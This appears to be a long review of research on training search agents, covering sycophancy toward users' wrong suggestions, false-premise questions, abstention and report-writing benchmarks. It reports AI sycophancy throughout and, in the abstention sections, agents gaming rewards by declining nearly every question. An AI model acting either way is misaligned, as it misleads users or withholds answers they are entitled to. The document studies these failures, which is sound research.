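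The same distinction applies to searching. On a trivia question, a query that tests a candidate answer can often refute it. If an agent searches for Andrew Wood's earlier bands to check the guess "Green River", it will read about Malfunkshun instead. On the minimum-wage question, searching for studies that find job losses is like testing 8, 10 and 12, because the search will find some whichever view is better supported. A useful query could turn up evidence against the suggestion, such as a search for research reviews or for strong studies that find no losses.

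Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test their guesses more critically. They collected the tests that Qwen3-8B proposed when told to try opposites, then trained the same model to produce such tests without the instruction. The trained model did better at a different game, in which the player has to discover which objects switch on a machine, and at correcting wrong answers to mathematics problems. Given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% for the original model, and 40% in a second set, compared with 30%. A larger model improved by less, and its gains in mathematics could have been due to chance.

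This is the best evidence so far that training on a narrow task can change how a model tests its ideas on other tasks, which is one step in the suspected causal chain. But Jhaveri and colleagues taught a good habit by imitation, and their tasks involved no searching, so a short-answer reward might not teach a bad habit that spreads in the same way.

### Sycophancy as a rival cause

If an agent accepts a user's wrong suggestion, the most obvious explanation is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. Language models often show this tendency, and the usual explanation for it doesn't involve training on short answers. According to that explanation, summarised in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), developers train assistants by rewarding the kinds of response that people rate highly. People tend to give higher ratings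 to responses that agree with them, so the training can reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reviews some of the evidence for this account. Ethan Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with model size and with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants and traced it partly to human judgments that reward agreement.

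Short-answer training on Natural Questions and HotpotQA gives an agent no practice at resisting wrong suggestions, because the questions don't include a user's guess. If they came with wrong guesses, the reward would discourage sycophancy, since an agent that accepted the guess would score 0 and one that checked it and disagreed could score 1.

Short-answer training could still contribute indirectly. An agent that has learned to test its own guesses from memory might test a user's guess the same way, by searching for the suggested name, finding a page that supports it, and answering. Luna's queries look much like this, but an agent that tends to agree with users could produce the same queries.

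One way to compare the explanations is to vary the source of the wrong answer. If wrong hints work mainly because agents tend to agree with users, they should have more influence when the user states them. In Pagadala and colleagues' search runs, agents repeated wrong hints from the user 20.3% of the time and wrong hints from the assistant 14.7% of the time, but those hints also differed in wording. When the wording was the same, the user's hint had 7 points more influence on Qwen3.5 and 7 points less on Nemotron. The average difference was zero, with a confidence interval of 6 points either way.

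Xiao and Yu's results suggest that the loss of accuracy has more to do with the hypothesis coming from the user than with the agent having one before it searches. In one version of their test, the agent had to state its own hypothesis first. No model became detectably less accurate, and GLM-5 improved. But the comparison is weak, because the agent's own hypothesis would seldom have been the wrong answer that the user suggested. A model is unlikely to come up with an invented name like Maren Corvane unless someone mentions it.

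Shapira and colleagues ran the most careful test of the user's role, though without a search tool. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer correctly and added a claim that supported a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. They followed it far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's option.

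It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is partly a general tendency to revise answers in response to new text, giving too much weight to the user's claim.

This doesn't rule out preference training as the origin. A model that people rewarded for agreeing with users may keep agreeing even when told that nobody is watching. In both versions, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only factual accuracy would affect their score, which may have weakened any tendency to please. Their experiment is better evidence about what triggers the behaviour than about which training produced it.

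Tran's experiments also suggest that the content of a suggestion matters more than the act of disagreeing. When users asked open models to try again, or agreed with them, the models almost never corrected a wrong answer. They often corrected it when the user stated the right answer, and often abandoned a right answer when the user stated a plausible wrong one. Objections that offered no alternative made answers less stable but didn't push them in a particular direction. For a search agent, then, "I think it was Corvane" may be more dangerous than "I doubt it was Vantiel", because it supplies a name that the agent can put into its queries and its answer.

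Reducing sycophancy may damage a model's ordinary ability to learn from context if the two overlap. In each of two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less likely to follow a user's wrong claim, but also less likely to accept a correction from a reliable source. A search agent that doesn't accept such corrections will read counter-evidence without using it. A developer who trains an agent to resist users' wrong claims should therefore check that it still accepts corrections from documents.

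### What differences between models can't show

GPT-5.6 Luna lost 43.5 points in Xiao and Yu's test, and Claude Opus 5 lost none. OpenAI's search training may have caused Luna's loss, but the two models also differ in size, original training data, preference training and training to use tools. Neither Xiao and Yu nor Pagadala and colleagues could vary one of these while keeping the rest the same.

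Results also varied between models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 15.2 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost none that Xiao and Yu could detect. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron are similar in size, but Nemotron lost almost ten times as much accuracy when the user insisted. Short-answer training could explain any of these differences, but so could preference training, how well a model reads conflicting documents, or how it words queries by default.

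A model's ranking can also change with the test. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments without search, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time, on questions where half of the suggestions were correct. In Xiao and Yu's test, where the models had a search tool and were asked to check, neither lost a detectable amount of accuracy. Sonnet 5 may defer to the user when it has no other source but follow documents when it has them. Testing an assistant without search is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle the same suggestion with search.

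Even if a comparison of many models found that agents with more short-answer training followed users' wrong suggestions more often, the cause would be uncertain. Their developers might also have used more preference training, or a different kind. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test one model before and after short-answer training, using the same wrong suggestions both times.

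## Questions that rest on a false assumption

A user can mislead an agent without suggesting an answer, by asking a question that assumes something false. The earlier question about why Andrew Wood left Mother Love Bone rests on the false *presupposition*, or premise, that he left. Any direct answer, such as a quarrel or a better offer, confirms that premise.

An agent can respond to the question in four ways:

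| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer within the premise | "He left after a quarrel about money." |
| Correct the premise | "He didn't leave. He died while he was the band's singer." |
| Ask for clarification | "Do you mean why the band ended?" |
| Abstain | "I couldn't find out why he left." |

Correcting the false assumption is the best response here, because abstaining leaves the user believing that Wood left. Asking for clarification suits a question with missing information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state. Abstaining suits a question that nobody can answer yet.

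### Searching for something that doesn't exist

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use the question "How many eggs do tigers lay?" in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. No page gives the number, and hardly anyone would write a page saying that tigers don't lay eggs. A search will probably return pages about tigers and pages about eggs. A page that says tigers give birth to two to four cubs would show that the question rests on a false assumption, but only if the agent stops looking for a number of eggs and notices the conflict. An agent that expects every question to have an answer may conclude that it hasn't searched hard enough.

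Xie and colleagues built a test of 1,188 questions. Half are answerable, and the rest have false premises, lack necessary information or ask about something unknown. They tested six models and had a language model sort the retrieved documents into those that misleadingly supported an answer and those that showed the question couldn't be answered. The table shows how often the models avoided directly answering an unanswerable question.

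| Documents retrieved | Avoided a direct answer (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Only misleading ones | 16–20% |
| Misleading ones at least as common | 36–57% |
| Misleading ones less common | 72–84% |
| None misleading | 89–99% |

Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions showed that the question had no answer. The table may overstate how much such documents help, since the questions they were retrieved for may also be the easiest to recognise as flawed. When Xie and colleagues added ten such documents per question to the collection, the average rate rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suspect that the new documents ranked too low in the search results or that misleading ones outnumbered them.

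Another remedy is for the search tool to report when it finds nothing useful. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that when the tool refused and explained why, abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 243% for Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5. This helped little with Search-R1, which answered from memory. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also answered from memory, so short-answer training may not be why Search-R1 does.

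### With and without search

Xie and colleagues define abstention as deliberately withholding a direct answer. This includes saying "I don't know", asking for clarification, giving an essential caveat, and stating that the question has no answer. A model that says only "I don't know" when asked about tiger eggs therefore gets the same credit as one that explains how tigers reproduce.

They tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool, allowing up to ten searches per question. The averages were:

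| Questions | Desired response | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| False premise | Abstention | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing information | Abstention | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Answer unknown | Abstention | 65.0% | 60.4% |

Search helped models answer ordinary questions but made them worse at handling questions with false premises. The harm seems modest for most models and severe for a few. Much of the average decline comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate on false-premise questions fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. The average for the other eight models fell only from about 68% to 64%, and two of them improved.

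Xie and colleagues also compare three OpenAI systems: GPT-4o mini, the reasoning model o4-mini, and the deep-research version of o4-mini. Answer accuracy rises and abstention falls from each system to the next. The drop in abstention may not come from more training in reasoning and search, because the cost figures indicate that GPT-4o mini ran without search. When GPT-4o mini and o4-mini could both search, o4-mini abstained slightly more often overall, at 49.2% against 47.6%.

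The two versions of Qwen3-235B make a fairer comparison. With search, the ordinary version abstained on 68.2% of false-premise questions, and the version trained for extended reasoning abstained on 65.1%. The gap was wider without search (69.3% against 63.5%), so search training probably doesn't explain it. The test didn't include an agent like Search-R1.

A further experiment put the test question at the end of a conversation. GPT-4o mini became less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while its abstention rate held steady or rose slightly after a series of unanswerable ones. The experiment involved no retraining, but the result makes it plausible that training on answerable questions leads a model to treat later questions as answerable too.

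### A false step in a longer question

A false premise is harder to notice when it is one step in a chain. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HopRefusalBench*, a separate team, wrote 889 flawed questions that need two to five steps of reasoning. Of these, 486 contain a false premise, and the rest lack information or have no known answer. The flaw can come at the beginning, in the middle or at the end:

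- **Beginning:** "In which city did the band that Andrew Wood joined after leaving Mother Love Bone form?"
- **Middle:** "In which city did the band that the singer on 'Apple' joined after leaving Mother Love Bone form?"
- **End:** "Why did the singer on 'Apple' leave his band?"

The first two examples are illustrations, not items from the benchmark. In both, the agent can skip the false step because the question seems to be about a city. In the last example, the agent has nothing left to look up once it reaches the false step.

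The benchmark is stricter than the test by Xie, Gopinath and colleagues. A model passes only if it declines, asks for clarification or qualifies its answer for the right reason. The table shows results for ten models, without search and with up to eight searches. "Answered anyway" means the model treated the question as sound.

| Model | Failed | Answered anyway | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
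| Qwen3.5-397B | 58.6% → 57.1% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.5% → 70.5% | 59.3% → 59.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.4% → 73.2% | 47.4% → 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% → 74.8% | 68.8% → 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 63.2% → 76.0% | 58.7% → 39.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 64.5% → 81.3% | 60.6% → 39.4% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.4% → 83.0% | 64.2% → 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.6% → 83.8% | 47.2% → 26.1% | 54.8% |
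| GLM-5.2 | 73.9% → 84.4% | 72.0% → 32.5% | 51.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.5% → 86.2% | 74.6% → 35.5% | 50.4% |

Search raised the failure rate of nine of the ten models, but eight of the ten answered questions with false assumptions less often when they could search. Most of the extra failures came from models that used all eight allowed searches and never replied. A commercial product would probably make them reply at that point, and the benchmark can't show whether they would then correct the false assumption or invent an answer.

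Every model handled false premises better than other flaws, probably because a document can contradict them directly. The models still failed on 41% to 83% of these questions. The flaw's position in the question also mattered, as GPT-5.4 passed 38.5% of questions with the flaw at the end and 7.8% of those with it in the middle.

Failure to find the evidence explains only part of this. In some runs, the model retrieved a document that exposed the flaw before it had noticed the flaw itself. In 16% to 42% of those runs, depending on the model, it kept searching and then answered the flawed question. When models declined or objected, they usually gave the right reason. GLM-5.1, which had the highest failure rate, gave the right reason in 123 of the 125 cases where it declined or objected.

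The ten models are general-purpose, with their thinking modes turned off, and none is a dedicated search agent like Search-R1. *HopRefusalBench* therefore shows that the problem is common in recent models but can't show whether short-answer training causes it. About one in ten of its questions also failed a manual quality check.

### The cost of checking every premise

An agent could check every premise before answering, but this can make it worse at ordinary questions. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*) tested premise-checking methods on both ordinary questions and questions with false premises. In almost all settings, methods that were better at catching false premises did worse on ordinary questions, because they also "corrected" things that were true.

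The fact-check was the weak point. Wang and colleagues gave models presuppositions one at a time and asked whether each was true. On one set built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, Qwen2.5-7B with a few retrieved passages rejected 96.7% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 32.0% of the true ones. Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, however, it accepted only 31% of the true presuppositions.

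Even Gemini's better result would produce many mistaken objections in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found a false premise in about 13%. If an assistant received 1,000 such questions, with one presupposition each, and checked them as accurately as Gemini did on the Wikidata set, it would catch about 122 of the 130 false premises. It would also wrongly reject about 206 of the 870 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

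Wang and colleagues combine the scores for the two kinds of question as

overall score = 0.13 × (score on false premises) + 0.87 × (score on true premises).

With these weights, a method must gain 6.7 points on false premises for every point it loses on true ones. None of the special methods achieved this, and simply asking the model to answer scored best overall. The weighting assumes the two mistakes are equally bad, which is doubtful in medicine, where accepting a false premise could lead to the wrong treatment. The 13% is also a rough estimate from a small sample, and earlier studies of natural questions found 21% and 25%.

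Better evidence can reduce the number of mistaken objections. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, April 2025) proposed checking premises against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The system rewrites the question as a formal statement, retrieves the matching part of the graph and asks a model whether the two conflict. If they do, it adds a note to the question warning of a false premise.

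On questions about the arts, the best version raised the accuracy of detecting false premises from 69.2% to 95.2% and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of sound questions. GPT-4o mini's share of correct answers rose from 83.8% to 92.4%. A general warning that the question might contain a false premise also raised it to 92.4%, but lowered accuracy for two other models.

The test was also unusually easy. One question was whether Hercules is a cast member of a *Lord of the Rings* film, which doesn't really presuppose anything, since "no" is a good answer. The questions also came from the graph, whereas an agent on the open web would first have to work out what "Why did Andrew Wood leave?" assumes, and then find a reliable page about it.

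### Short-answer training and declining to answer

Nearly every short-answer training question has a true premise and an answer, so an agent that objects or declines to answer earns no reward. If this causes the problem, it should help to add flawed questions whose reference answer is "false premise" or "not enough information". A program can check these answers as easily as a name. The cause would then be the choice of questions rather than the short-answer format.

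In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested directly for the suspected damage by comparing a model before and after training. They took questions from HotpotQA and a similar set, removed the passages that stated the answer from the searchable collection, and told the model it could abstain. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of the questions before training with Search-R1's recipe and on only 3% to 14% afterward, depending on the training run. The drop came within the first 100 steps.

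This counts as distortion, but the original model was poor at judging when to abstain. All the models Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the training also removed many needless refusals. The drop in abstentions also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on just 5.0% of these questions before training and 2.8% after.

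The training also doesn't always erase the ability to decline. The published Search-R1 almost never abstained with its own prompt, but it abstained on 36.6% of the questions when the prompt offered the option. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) gave models a fixed set of passages and a single turn. In that setting, Search-R1 declined 42% of questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the baseline model. It may have declined because it could not search again, as it normally would.

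### Adding unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that standard reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusals of unanswerable math problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable largely restored these refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried this with search agents and got much less predictable results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different shares of unanswerable questions, rewarding only correct responses. Some agents began reinforcement learning directly, while others first learned to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. All the test questions had answers.

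| Unanswerable training questions | Direct start: declined | Direct start: correct | After imitation: declined | After imitation: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

With a direct start, making 10% of the training questions unanswerable made the agent a little more cautious without reducing its accuracy, while making 30% unanswerable led it to decline more than half of a set of answerable questions. One likely reason is that declining became an easy way to earn rewards. When 30% of the questions are unanswerable, an agent that always declines scores 0.30, and one that always answers scores less unless it gets at least 43% of the answerable questions right (0.30 ÷ 0.70), which is hard early in training.

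After imitation, the extra questions had almost no effect, perhaps because the agent rarely declined to answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per question. If the agent declined 0.2% of the time, only about 3% of the groups for unanswerable questions would contain a refusal (1 − 0.998¹⁶). In the other 97%, every attempt would score zero, so the outcome reward would not train the agent to decline.

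A small fixed reward for declining can teach the agent to decline almost every question. With a direct start and a reward of 0.05, Zhang and colleagues' agent declined 99.9% of the test questions. This happens partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If 15 attempts are wrong and one declines, the refusal gets an advantage of √15 ≈ 3.87 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. Yang and colleagues proved the equivalent result for penalties on wrong answers, and avoided the collapse into refusal by leaving out the division. *BAPO* (2026) also found that agents defaulted to "I don't know" when that response earned 0.5 in groups with no correct answer.

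Zhang and colleagues' own solution sets a separate reward for declining each question, which is larger when an earlier version of the agent seldom got that question right. After imitation, their preferred setting raised accuracy on the questions the agent answered from 55.9% to 66.2%, but lowered accuracy over all questions from 55.2% to 52.9%. The caution may not carry over to other tests. When Yang and colleagues ran the published agent on their questions with the evidence removed, it never declined to answer.

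Yang and colleagues first train an agent to imitate example searches, some of which end in abstention. The agent then practises on questions with the evidence removed, where "abstain" earns the full reward. It loses 0.1 for a wrong answer. This agent abstained on 37.6% of the test questions with missing evidence, compared with 1.4% for an agent trained with exact match on the same questions with their evidence intact. An agent trained without the penalty abstained on 20.6% in a single run, lower than the 33.1% after imitation alone.

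The choice of questions, the example runs and the penalty for a wrong answer all affect whether an agent declines to answer. A developer can change all three and still use short answers that a program can check. This counts against the idea that the short format itself makes agents unwilling to decline.

### From abstaining to correcting

These search experiments reward abstention, and none shows that an agent learned to correct a false premise. An agent trained to say "not enough information" may say the same about Andrew Wood's departure, when it should say that he never left. If a judge model graded the answers, a short reference answer such as "he never left the band" could be used to reward the correction. The training would also need similar questions with true premises, or the agent might learn to object to everything, like the fact-checkers that Wang and colleagues tested.

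Researchers have taught related skills to models that do not use search. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to help vision-language models recognise false premises. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) uses it to teach models to ask for clarification when a problem lacks necessary information. Both suggest that rewards can teach models to do more than abstain, though a search agent also has to decide which premise to look up and whether to believe what it finds.

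An agent that learns to reject false assumptions in short questions might also fail to do so in longer tasks. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) argues that routine task requests suppress such corrections. One of its test requests is for an analysis of how the 2024 merger between OpenAI and Anthropic, which never happened, affected the AI industry. An agent that reliably answers "false premise" when asked for the merger's date might still write the analysis, because the request calls for a report and the agent has practised objecting only to trivia questions.

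## Comparing models trained on short answers and on open-ended tasks

Some developers now train search agents directly on open-ended questions and usually compare them with agents trained on short answers. These comparisons are the closest existing evidence of how short-answer training affects research reports. They don't cover contested questions or questions with built-in assumptions, because none of the benchmarks was designed to test those.

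### How DR Tulu learns to write reports

Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu-8B from Qwen3-8B, a general model from Alibaba. They first trained it to imitate example runs that ended in either reports or short answers. They then used reinforcement learning with a rubric reward on about 9,000 questions, all of which call for long answers.

The rubrics change during training. For most questions, a language model reads search results for the question and writes an initial set of criteria, which apply throughout training. At each step, the agent attempts the question eight times. The language model compares the attempts and proposes new criteria based on the differences between good and bad ones. The system drops any new criterion on which all eight attempts score the same, and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the most varied scores.

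Suppose all eight reports on the minimum wage describe studies that find job losses, but only four describe studies that find none. A new criterion about the job-loss studies can't separate the reports, so it is dropped. A criterion about the studies that find no losses separates the reports well, so it stays, and the agent learns to include those studies.

If none of the eight attempts finds those studies, only the first set of criteria can require them. Those criteria depend on a search that uses the user's own words. For "Why do minimum-wage rises cost jobs?", the search might return only one side of the debate, and the rubric could then reward a one-sided report.

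DR Tulu also gets a bonus for searching, equal to the number of searches divided by three, up to 1. This directly rewards the first three searches, which Search-R1's reward doesn't do. Even so, DR Tulu's average number of tool calls fell early in training, rose slowly, and fell again after thousands of steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that the last fall came from the limits on length and tool calls. If so, those limits can discourage searching under a rubric reward as well as a short-answer one.

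### Scores on four long-form benchmarks

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu and other agents on four benchmarks that require long answers: ScholarQA (scientific literature), HealthBench (health conversations), ResearchQA (academic questions) and DeepResearch Bench (general research). The last column is calculated from their scores and leaves out ScholarQA.

| Model | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average | Without ScholarQA |
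|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with search, untrained | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 | 58.0 |

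ASearcher, Search-R1, WebExplorer and Tongyi DeepResearch were all trained mainly on short-answer questions. HealthBench scores can be negative because the benchmark deducts points for harmful responses.

Search-R1's average is less than half that of the untrained Qwen3-8B, but this gap can't show whether Search-R1's training helped or did harm. Search-R1 comes from the older Qwen2.5 family, and the comparison includes no score for an untrained Qwen2.5 model.

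The scoring of citations also distorts the ranking. The ScholarQA score averages four measures, two of which concern citations. None of the short-answer agents produced citations, so they scored zero on both and could reach at most 50 overall. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 46.5. Without ScholarQA, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8. Missing citations make claims harder for users to check, but they don't show that an agent searched badly or left out important evidence.

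An agent may also score badly because it doesn't write a full report. Shao and colleagues asked every agent for one, but a model trained to answer in two or three words may not follow that instruction well. In their results, WebThinker-32B, another open research agent, averaged 28.9 in its default mode and 50.2 in a report mode, where a fixed procedure guides it through researching and writing. The model needed no further training to make this gain, so a model can score low despite having abilities that a different procedure would bring out. This may explain some of Search-R1's deficit.

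### An untrained model has more than one score

The original model's score, which any test of distortion needs, depends heavily on the search set-up. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, also tested untrained Qwen3-8B before training their own agent from it. They used different search tools from the DR Tulu team. Shao and colleagues had also tried giving the model ten search results for the user's question, with no chance to search further. The scores on the three benchmarks that both teams used were:

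| How untrained Qwen3-8B got its information | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own searches, DR Tulu's tools | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 23.5 |
| Ten results for the user's question | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| Its own searches, RubricEM's tools | 24.5 | 58.4 | 28.2 | 37.0 |

With DR Tulu's tools, the same model scored 13.5 points higher on these benchmarks when it couldn't choose its own searches. An untrained model may use the tools clumsily, in which case any training that teaches it to use them will appear to improve its research.

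WebExplorer-8B is the most useful short-answer agent to compare with these figures because it is the same size as Qwen3-8B and appears to have been trained from it, though Shao and colleagues don't list the base models of the agents they compare. It averages 45.1 on the three benchmarks, 8.1 points above the best untrained score. So one agent trained mainly on short answers writes better reports than its probable starting model, even when that model has a favourable set-up.

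This result is evidence against the idea that short-answer training generally damages research reports, but it can't show that the reward caused the improvement. WebExplorer ran in its own software with its own tools, and it may have learned good habits from example runs before reinforcement learning.

### Imitating short answers only

Shao and colleagues varied the kind of training more carefully in the imitation stage, where they compared versions of Qwen3-8B trained on all the example runs, only the long-form runs, only the short-form runs, and no example runs.

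Leaving out the long-form runs substantially lowered scores on every long-form benchmark. Leaving out the short-form runs hardly affected those scores but noticeably hurt short-answer performance, for instance on 2Wiki, a set of multi-step questions. Shao and colleagues conclude that short-form examples alone don't reliably transfer to open-ended research.

They draw this conclusion by comparing the short-form model with the one that had all the examples, so it describes a shortfall.

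The two sets of examples differed in size and number of tool calls as well as answer length. The long-form set had about 10,250 runs and the short-form set about 5,800. The long-form runs averaged between 3.1 and 5.4 tool calls, depending on the source of the questions. Most of the short-form groups averaged between 2.3 and 3.7, although the runs on difficult BrowseComp-style questions averaged 8.6. Training on the short-form runs therefore meant fewer examples and mostly shorter searches. Because this stage used imitation, the result also doesn't show what a short-answer reward would do.

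Long-form scores improved substantially with only 5% of the full mixture, or about 800 runs, and largely levelled off after half the data. Qwen3-8B seems to learn the basics of report-writing from a few hundred examples. If short-answer training suppressed those basics, a similar number of examples might restore them, but Shao and colleagues didn't test this.

### Open-ended training can also lower scores

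Training with a rubric reward doesn't always produce better reports either. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues trained an early version of DR Tulu that had finished its imitation stage for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric, using only questions about scientific literature.

| Rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
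| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Written for each question, without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written for each question, from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

After training with the general rubric, the agent improved on ScholarQA, which resembles its training questions, and got worse on the other three benchmarks. The criteria listed in the rubric were comprehensive coverage, thorough discussion, few factual errors and a coherent argument. The declines were between 1.5 and 3.6 points, small enough that chance could explain some of them. Still, this before-and-after comparison suggests that open-ended training can distort how a model handles other open-ended questions.

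One reason may be that vague criteria are easy to satisfy. Almost any report on the minimum wage would satisfy "discusses the employment evidence", while "reports studies that find no job losses" requires the agent to have found some. Shao and colleagues call the more specific kind assertive. Assertive criteria made up 22% of those a model wrote without searching and 56% of those it wrote from search results.

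DR Tulu's final training run used more varied questions and changing rubrics, and lasted 4,000 steps. It improved all four scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points over imitation alone. The largest gain was on ScholarQA, where better citations account for about 11 of the 16 points. The short experiment matters for interpreting any future result about short answers because, if a model writes worse reports after training on trivia, the cause might be the short-answer reward or the narrow choice of questions. Only a comparison with equally narrow open-ended training could separate the two causes.

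### Rewarding the search as well as the report

Li and colleagues tried to make the rubric reward more precise. Their agent plans, researches, reviews its evidence and writes the answer. A judge model scores each of these four stages, and some of the credit for later stages passes back to earlier ones. An agent that finds studies on both sides of the minimum-wage debate but writes a poor report can therefore still get credit for its research.

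Several training runs started from the same model and used the same search tools for 600 steps each. The runs that scored every stage reached a higher average than the run that scored only the answer, which used DR Tulu's method. This is a well-matched comparison of two ways to reward reports, but it doesn't show how reports compare with short answers as training tasks, because none of the runs used a short-answer reward.

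After 1,400 steps, the full agent averaged 55.5 on HealthBench, ResearchQA, DeepResearch Bench and ResearchRubrics, another collection of research tasks. It had averaged 49.2 after imitation, and untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 33.9. Much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning began, as it did with DR Tulu. Differences between a finished open-ended agent and a finished short-answer agent may therefore also come from the example runs each learned to imitate.

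### Two agents from the same base model

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the two Xie teams that studied false premises, remove one of these problems in *QUEST*. They trained an agent on a mixture of open-ended tasks and objective ones, which a program can check against web sources. One version, QUEST-30B, starts from the same model as Tongyi DeepResearch, Qwen3-30B-A3B. *QUEST* describes Tongyi's artificial training questions as having single answers.

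| Benchmark | What it asks for | Tongyi DeepResearch | QUEST-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | One obscure fact | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | One difficult answer | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | One answer, often after several steps | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | One fact from a fixed collection | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| WideSearch | A broad collection of facts | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Facts that meet many conditions, with citations | 16.7 | 28.6 |
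| DeepResearch Bench | A report | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | A report | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Tongyi DeepResearch scored higher than QUEST on three of the four tests that require a single answer, and QUEST scored higher on all the tests that require more than that. Two of QUEST's largest leads are on WideSearch and Mind2Web 2, where a program can check the results. The important difference between tasks may therefore be whether they require finding one thing or many, rather than whether the answers can be checked. If so, a developer could improve a short-answer model's results on open-ended tasks by training it on questions that need broad coverage, and could still check the answers automatically.

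The evidence for this is limited, because Xie and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch themselves on the three benchmarks where QUEST's lead is largest, and an agent often scores lower when another team runs it. On DeepResearch Bench, where they used a published score for Tongyi, QUEST leads by only 4.8 points. QUEST also has advantages unrelated to its training questions, including a second model that summarises its findings when the text gets too long.

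Tongyi DeepResearch was also QUEST's teacher. Xie and colleagues had it attempt their training tasks, kept the attempts that scored well, and trained QUEST to imitate them. For open-ended tasks, GPT-5.2 polished the final reports before QUEST was trained on them. QUEST then wrote better reports than Tongyi. Tongyi's searches must have been good enough to support at least some strong reports, so part of its weakness is probably in how it writes up what it finds.

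### A drop caused by imitation

Xie and colleagues also tested a larger agent, QUEST-35B, at several points in its training. After learning to imitate the example runs, its starting model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did worse on open-ended tasks but better on most objective ones. Reinforcement learning on both kinds of task then raised the open-ended scores substantially.

The distortion was real but was later repaired. About 81% of the example runs (19,435 of 23,920) came from objective tasks, so the mixture may have biased the model towards fact-finding at the expense of reports. But many of those tasks required more than one short answer, and the model learned from them by imitation rather than from a reward. Another possible explanation is that the model picked up weaker habits from its teacher, which came from an older generation of models.

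The repair used only 269 open-ended tasks, alongside 864 objective ones. For an open-ended task, a judge model scores the agent's report and a reference report against the same rubric. If *A* is the score of the agent's report and *R* that of the reference, the comparison score is

*A* / (*A* + *R*).

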